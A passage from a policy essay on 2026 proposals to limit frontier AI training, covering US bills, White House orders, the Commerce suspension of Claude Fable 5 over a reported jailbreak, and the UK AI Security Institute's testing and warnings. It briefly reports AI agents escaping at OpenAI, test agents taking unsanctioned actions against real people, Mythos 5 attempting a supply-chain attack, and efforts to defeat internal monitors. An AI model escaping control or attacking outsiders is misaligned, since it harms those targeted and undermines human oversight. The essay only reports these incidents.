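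In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he asked whether an industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. The November principles partly address this concern, since they would give the decisive powers to public authorities. Zvi objects to a more basic assumption, that careful work can make the risks very small. He accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practice far from adequate for superintelligence.

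### Pausing or banning development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the federal government sets up an agency to protect the public. Sanders argues that slowing down isn't enough, comparing the situation to driving towards a cliff.

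Under the pause, even a developer with perfect security and unbreakable classifiers would have to wait for Congress to create the agency. The bill is therefore less targeted than a rule that makes training conditional on safeguards, though it would also prevent companies from winning permission to train by arguing that their safeguards are adequate.

Which models the ban would cover depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list some of the criteria: the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when someone tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would probably cover models already on sale, since GPT-6 Astra has broken into hardened networks in tests. If a model had to meet them all, the ban might not cover any existing model.

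Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, and would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

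Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Casar answered his essay within hours by saying that laws are better than blog posts.

### Misuse or loss of control

| Proposal | How far it reaches | Who could stop a developer | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Release | Energy Department, through compulsory tests | Both |
| FRONTIER Act | Development, in an emergency | Commerce Secretary | Both |
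| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of a dangerous system | Homeland Security Department | Mostly loss of control |
| Anthropic's draft | Release and use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Both |
| Amodei's principles | Training, from its start | A public authority | Both; the waiting period only loss of control |
| Sanders–Casar bill | All advanced development | The law itself | Mostly loss of control |

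The AI Kill Switch Act shows how strongly the events of July 2026 influenced Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its agents, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. The bill would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. A kill switch is useful against agents that run on the company's own computers, but it does nothing about a thief who runs a copy elsewhere and very little about a customer whose misuse looks like ordinary work.

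Two further proposals would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking: the AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. They would set no condition on training, but a careless company would expect to pay for more of the damage, which would make waiting more attractive.

### The White House's position

The Trump administration has opposed binding limits on developers and has tried to prevent states from setting their own. In December 2025, Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and asked officials to draft a national standard for Congress to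 pass. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

The administration has relied on cooperation from developers of frontier models. On 1 June 2026, Trump signed an order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, a developer may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. According to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, one purpose is to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure. The order addresses misuse and gives defenders a head start over attackers, but participation is voluntary and the order doesn't cover training.

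On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei regards it as support for the kind of outside scrutiny that embedded evaluators provide. Around the time of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

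The Accord could still have some effect. If a company publicly accepts an auditor and then ignores the findings, journalists, investors and perhaps a later prosecutor can use that against it. But the Accord sets no point at which a company must stop training, and Anthropic dropped a much more specific promise of its own in February 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The same administration has nonetheless carried out the most drastic federal intervention against a frontier model so far. On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, could use them. S&P Global (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably separate American from foreign users at that scale, so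 it switched both models off for everyone.

The government's order resulted in a worldwide shutdown, though it did not require one. It restricted training only to the extent that Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the models.

The reason appears to have been fear of misuse. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak that might help hackers, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

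Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the jailbreak was serious. The company says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

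Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over a single narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. The argument is self-interested but probably correct, since the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

### The law behind the order

Commerce used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, a device that lets the department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The letter cited two provisions:

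- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China;
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The first fits badly, because the order covered foreigners of every nationality and did not name a military-intelligence use. A more basic problem is also that, under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" only if the company *releases* it. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

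The government could reply that a user who collects enough answers can distil the model, so access amounts to a slow release. The Harvard essay finds this unpersuasive because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the regulations don't treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. Lawfare was somewhat more favourable to the government, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June to challenge the order.

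The case for applying export law is stronger for people who handle the weights themselves, including the engineers who train a model, because such handling is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard essay. The government might therefore be able to slow a training run by barring a company's foreign engineers from it. But American engineers could continue with whatever safeguards they had, so this would be a very poor way to make a company improve its defences against misuse.

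The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the end of the suspension on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first.

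### What the suspension changed

Critics from both parties objected to the method. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply equally to all. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said no review was necessary. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects that export controls work only where officials can watch physical goods pass through a chokepoint. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

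Kessler took a different lesson from it. When asked what would make the next company come forward under the voluntary June order, he said companies now know the department has tools to limit the spread of their models. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The White House's approach is therefore less permissive than its speeches suggest. Developers face few written rules, but an official may act against them suddenly and on grounds they can't predict. A company can't prepare for that as it could for a published test, and it gets no assurance in return for good safeguards.

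Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would restrict this kind of action. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to set aside an order that bypassed the procedure. But a future Secretary might avoid the clause by citing other grounds, such as military intelligence, as Lutnick's letter did. Anthropic's broader ban on action by other agencies would protect companies better but leave the government fewer options if the courts were slow.

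### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and now proposes federal safety requirements with independent verification and fines.

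These majorities aren't enough to impose a limit on training against the president's will. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The bills of 2026 also lapse when Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The same incoming leaders disagree about who should handle the bills. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, while some future committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills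 and respond quickly to incidents.

Outside audits seem the most likely subject for a compromise. Obernolte has already sponsored them, and the largest companies accepted an outside auditor in the Accord. A power to stop training in an emergency also has Republican support, through the FRONTIER Act. Amodei supports requiring developers to show safeguards before or during every frontier run, but so far no bill with a Republican sponsor contains that requirement. He promises to make legislation based on his principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose a strong bill once one exists, and the new Congress will soon be able to test that prediction.

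## What national AI institutes and research bodies have said

A regulator that had to judge a company's safeguards before a training run would need people who understand frontier models. Several governments already employ such people, in public bodies of three main kinds:

- A government testing institute evaluates models, often before release, and reports to ministers and developers. It may also publish its results.
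- A national research institute, such as Inria in France or the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, carries out scientific research, some of it on safeguards.
- A national academy or advisory council gathers experts to advise the government, usually in a written report.

These bodies can test, publish and advise, but they can seldom give orders. Ministers and legislators decide whether to act on their findings.

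### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the world's first government-backed AI safety body, according to the OECD. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. AISI tests leading models before and after release, and says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches".

That phrase concerns how companies build their models and doesn't describe a right to test a model halfway through training. AISI does see some work in progress, though. In November 2025 it published results from alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally. The companies chose to cooperate in both cases. AISI might not see the imaginary company's model until September, a month after staff started using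 it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced several of the tools that would be needed to make training conditional on safeguards. In 2024 it said that a safety case can cover "a particular training or deployment context", which is broader than the definition Feakins and colleagues use. In 2025 it published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse and an example safety case for such safeguards.

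AISI has also tested data filtering, one of the few safeguards a company can have in place before pretraining. In October 2026 it reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, which are specialised biology tools, was effective and selective but might not survive fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtered language models resisted fine-tuning well. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that filtering will be equally durable in every kind of model.

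None of this is a recommendation that governments limit training. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, which includes the AI Security Institute (AISI), said that the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was not meant to make policy recommendations. AISI states its own position most clearly in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. It warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge during development itself. But it adds that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with the companies on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

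This statement concerns AISI's own role and leaves open whether Parliament should impose requirements. AISI is a team of civil servants, who could hardly campaign for a law that ministers had not proposed. It would be wrong to count AISI as an opponent of conditions on training or to cite its warnings as support for them.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell gave a more pessimistic assessment on 29 November in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability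 to oversee and control them.

The directors' main concern was AI that helps build more capable AI. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they drew partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. The average OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

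The directors thought a danger would arise well before full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems, and the mistakes those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. This is also a problem for safety cases, because the executives who approve a training run may rely on evidence that no person has examined closely.

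The letter is mainly about control, but its central finding also applies to misuse. If nobody has reliable evidence that current techniques will work on a much more capable model, a company would struggle to show before pretraining that its safeguards will be strong enough. A cautious reader might conclude that companies should not train such models yet. AISI's next step was milder. Inc. Russia reports that the institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research and risk management. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* describes them as international standards, for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

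Voluntary standards look like a weak response to such a serious warning, though the directors admitted they did not know when or how much progress would speed up. Shortages of chips and training data could slow it, as could AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the directors' figures also came from the companies' own estimates.

### Access that companies and allies can withdraw

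AISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, and in September 2026 it found that other governments can influence that decision. At the start of the month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* quotes a letter in which de Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He noted that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

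Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an unnamed American official, who explains that "they're American companies" and says the policy applies to every new frontier model. In late 2024, by contrast, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

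A short delay could remove most of the value of a pre-release test. If AISI had to wait for American officials to use all 30 days of early access that Trump's June order allows, it would receive the imaginary company's model on the same day as the public.

The dispute seems to have eased by October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he acknowledged in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In August, he had defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

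In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Companies might be less willing to show their models to an institute that publicly demanded limits on training. AISI's silence on such limits may therefore reflect its need for access as much as its opinion of the evidence.

AISI also has its own containment problem. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents it was running took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and says that work remains. If a law required government testers to examine models during training, their test environments would have to meet the same standard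 as the companies'.

### The American centre

AISI's American counterpart is CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department and, like AISI, depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says they provide for pre-deployment evaluations and AI security research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in revised form.

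The agreements let officials learn about a dangerous ability before the public can use it, though they are not a policy recommendation. The Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which showed that it was willing to act against a particular model. The centre's findings could therefore lead to an order from the department, although the centre cannot issue one itself.

The centre is poorly equipped for a larger role. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Spending all of it on computing would cover the computing for about 25 investigations like METR's study of the Hugging Face break-in.

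Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. If the centre doesn't publish its conclusions, outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has altered them.

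Associated Press compares the AI centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The AI centre tests models, but it has stopped publishing its results and can't require a company to fix the problems it finds.

The White House has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. The council could recommend conditions on training, but the president would be free to ignore them.

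### Other institutes and joint research

The OECD lists further government institutes in Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, all modelled on Britain's. They cooperate through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. A year later they met in Seoul to continue work on common methods.

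Common testing methods would help a regulator. If British and Japanese testers gave a model different amounts of computing power or different software tools, one might find a dangerous ability that the other missed, and a company could cite the result it preferred. But countries can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability and still disagree about what to do when the score is high, so a government institute's membership of the network doesn't show what it thinks about limits on training.

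AISI announced a partnership with Inria in February 2024. In October 2025, it published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to give the model a hidden flaw. The researchers concluded that such attacks might be easier than previously thought. This is a good technical reason to check training data before pretraining, but it doesn't mean the Turing Institute supports a law requiring such checks.

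### The *International AI Safety Report 2026*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to a shared scientific assessment. The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the series it belongs to. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full control of the content.

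The International AI Safety Report 2026 does not recommend any particular policy. Its purpose, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, is to summarize the evidence for decision-makers. Anyone who cites the report as a call to restrict training, or as an argument against doing so, is adding a conclusion that was left out on purpose.

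According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts found that technical safeguards are improving but that people can still get around them. One method is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads. Open-weight models are particularly vulnerable. The experts also thought that risk management remained difficult because new abilities are unpredictable, researchers understand too little about how models work, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information.

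The experts describe an "evidence dilemma" in the timing of policy. As the law firm Wiggin explains it, the technology moves quickly while evidence about new risks and remedies arrives slowly. A government that acts early may restrict useful innovation on thin evidence, but one that waits may act too late.

A condition on training would not remove this dilemma, but the company, not the public, would bear the consequences of missing evidence. Whether that is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and scientific evidence alone can't settle that.

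The report is also separate from the personal opinions of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, who supported California's SB 1047, helped to write the European Union's code of practice, sits on AISI's advisory board and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. His support for SB 1047 is not the position of the report, AISI or Mila. Similarly, Australia's representative on the advisory panel, Liming Zhu, works for the national science agency, CSIRO, but his place on the panel doesn't make the report a statement of CSIRO's policy.

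### A separate regulator

British MPs have gone further than their expert advisers. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the country's protection against AI risks. One is insufficient controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release. The committee praised AISI but stressed that it "is not a regulator". It said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when it and the government assess a risk differently.

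The House of Commons select committee wants Parliament to pass an AI Safety and Security Bill in its next session. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the bill would create a regulator that could demand independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

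Under this division, the regulator would issue orders and AISI's scientists could keep working closely with companies, which might share less with a tester that could also punish them. Companies might still become guarded if they knew AISI would pass its findings to the regulator, so the committee also wants a legal power to obtain access to models.

The committee would require companies to submit safety assessments to independent scrutiny before they deploy high-risk systems. For the training stage, it mainly proposes containment and a power to pause. This division fits what a company can show at each stage. But a power to pause a run is weaker than a rule requiring the company to show its safeguards before the run starts, because the regulator would first have to notice a problem.

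A British regulator would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. An order to stop training might work against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The regulator's main threat against a company that trains in Texas would be to keep the finished model off the British market.

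Of the bodies compared below, only the committee has asked for a power to stop training, and its members are politicians.

| Body | Kind | Position on limits to frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Testing institute | Supports testing and voluntary standards, including during development; does not seek to impose requirements itself |
| CAISSI, United States | Testing institute | Tests models before release under voluntary agreements, which do not amount to a view on legal limits |
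| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Advisory council | The White House has asked it for a report on AI risks |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | International group of experts | Deliberately recommends no specific policy |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Parliamentary committee | Supports controls during training and a regulator with power to pause it |
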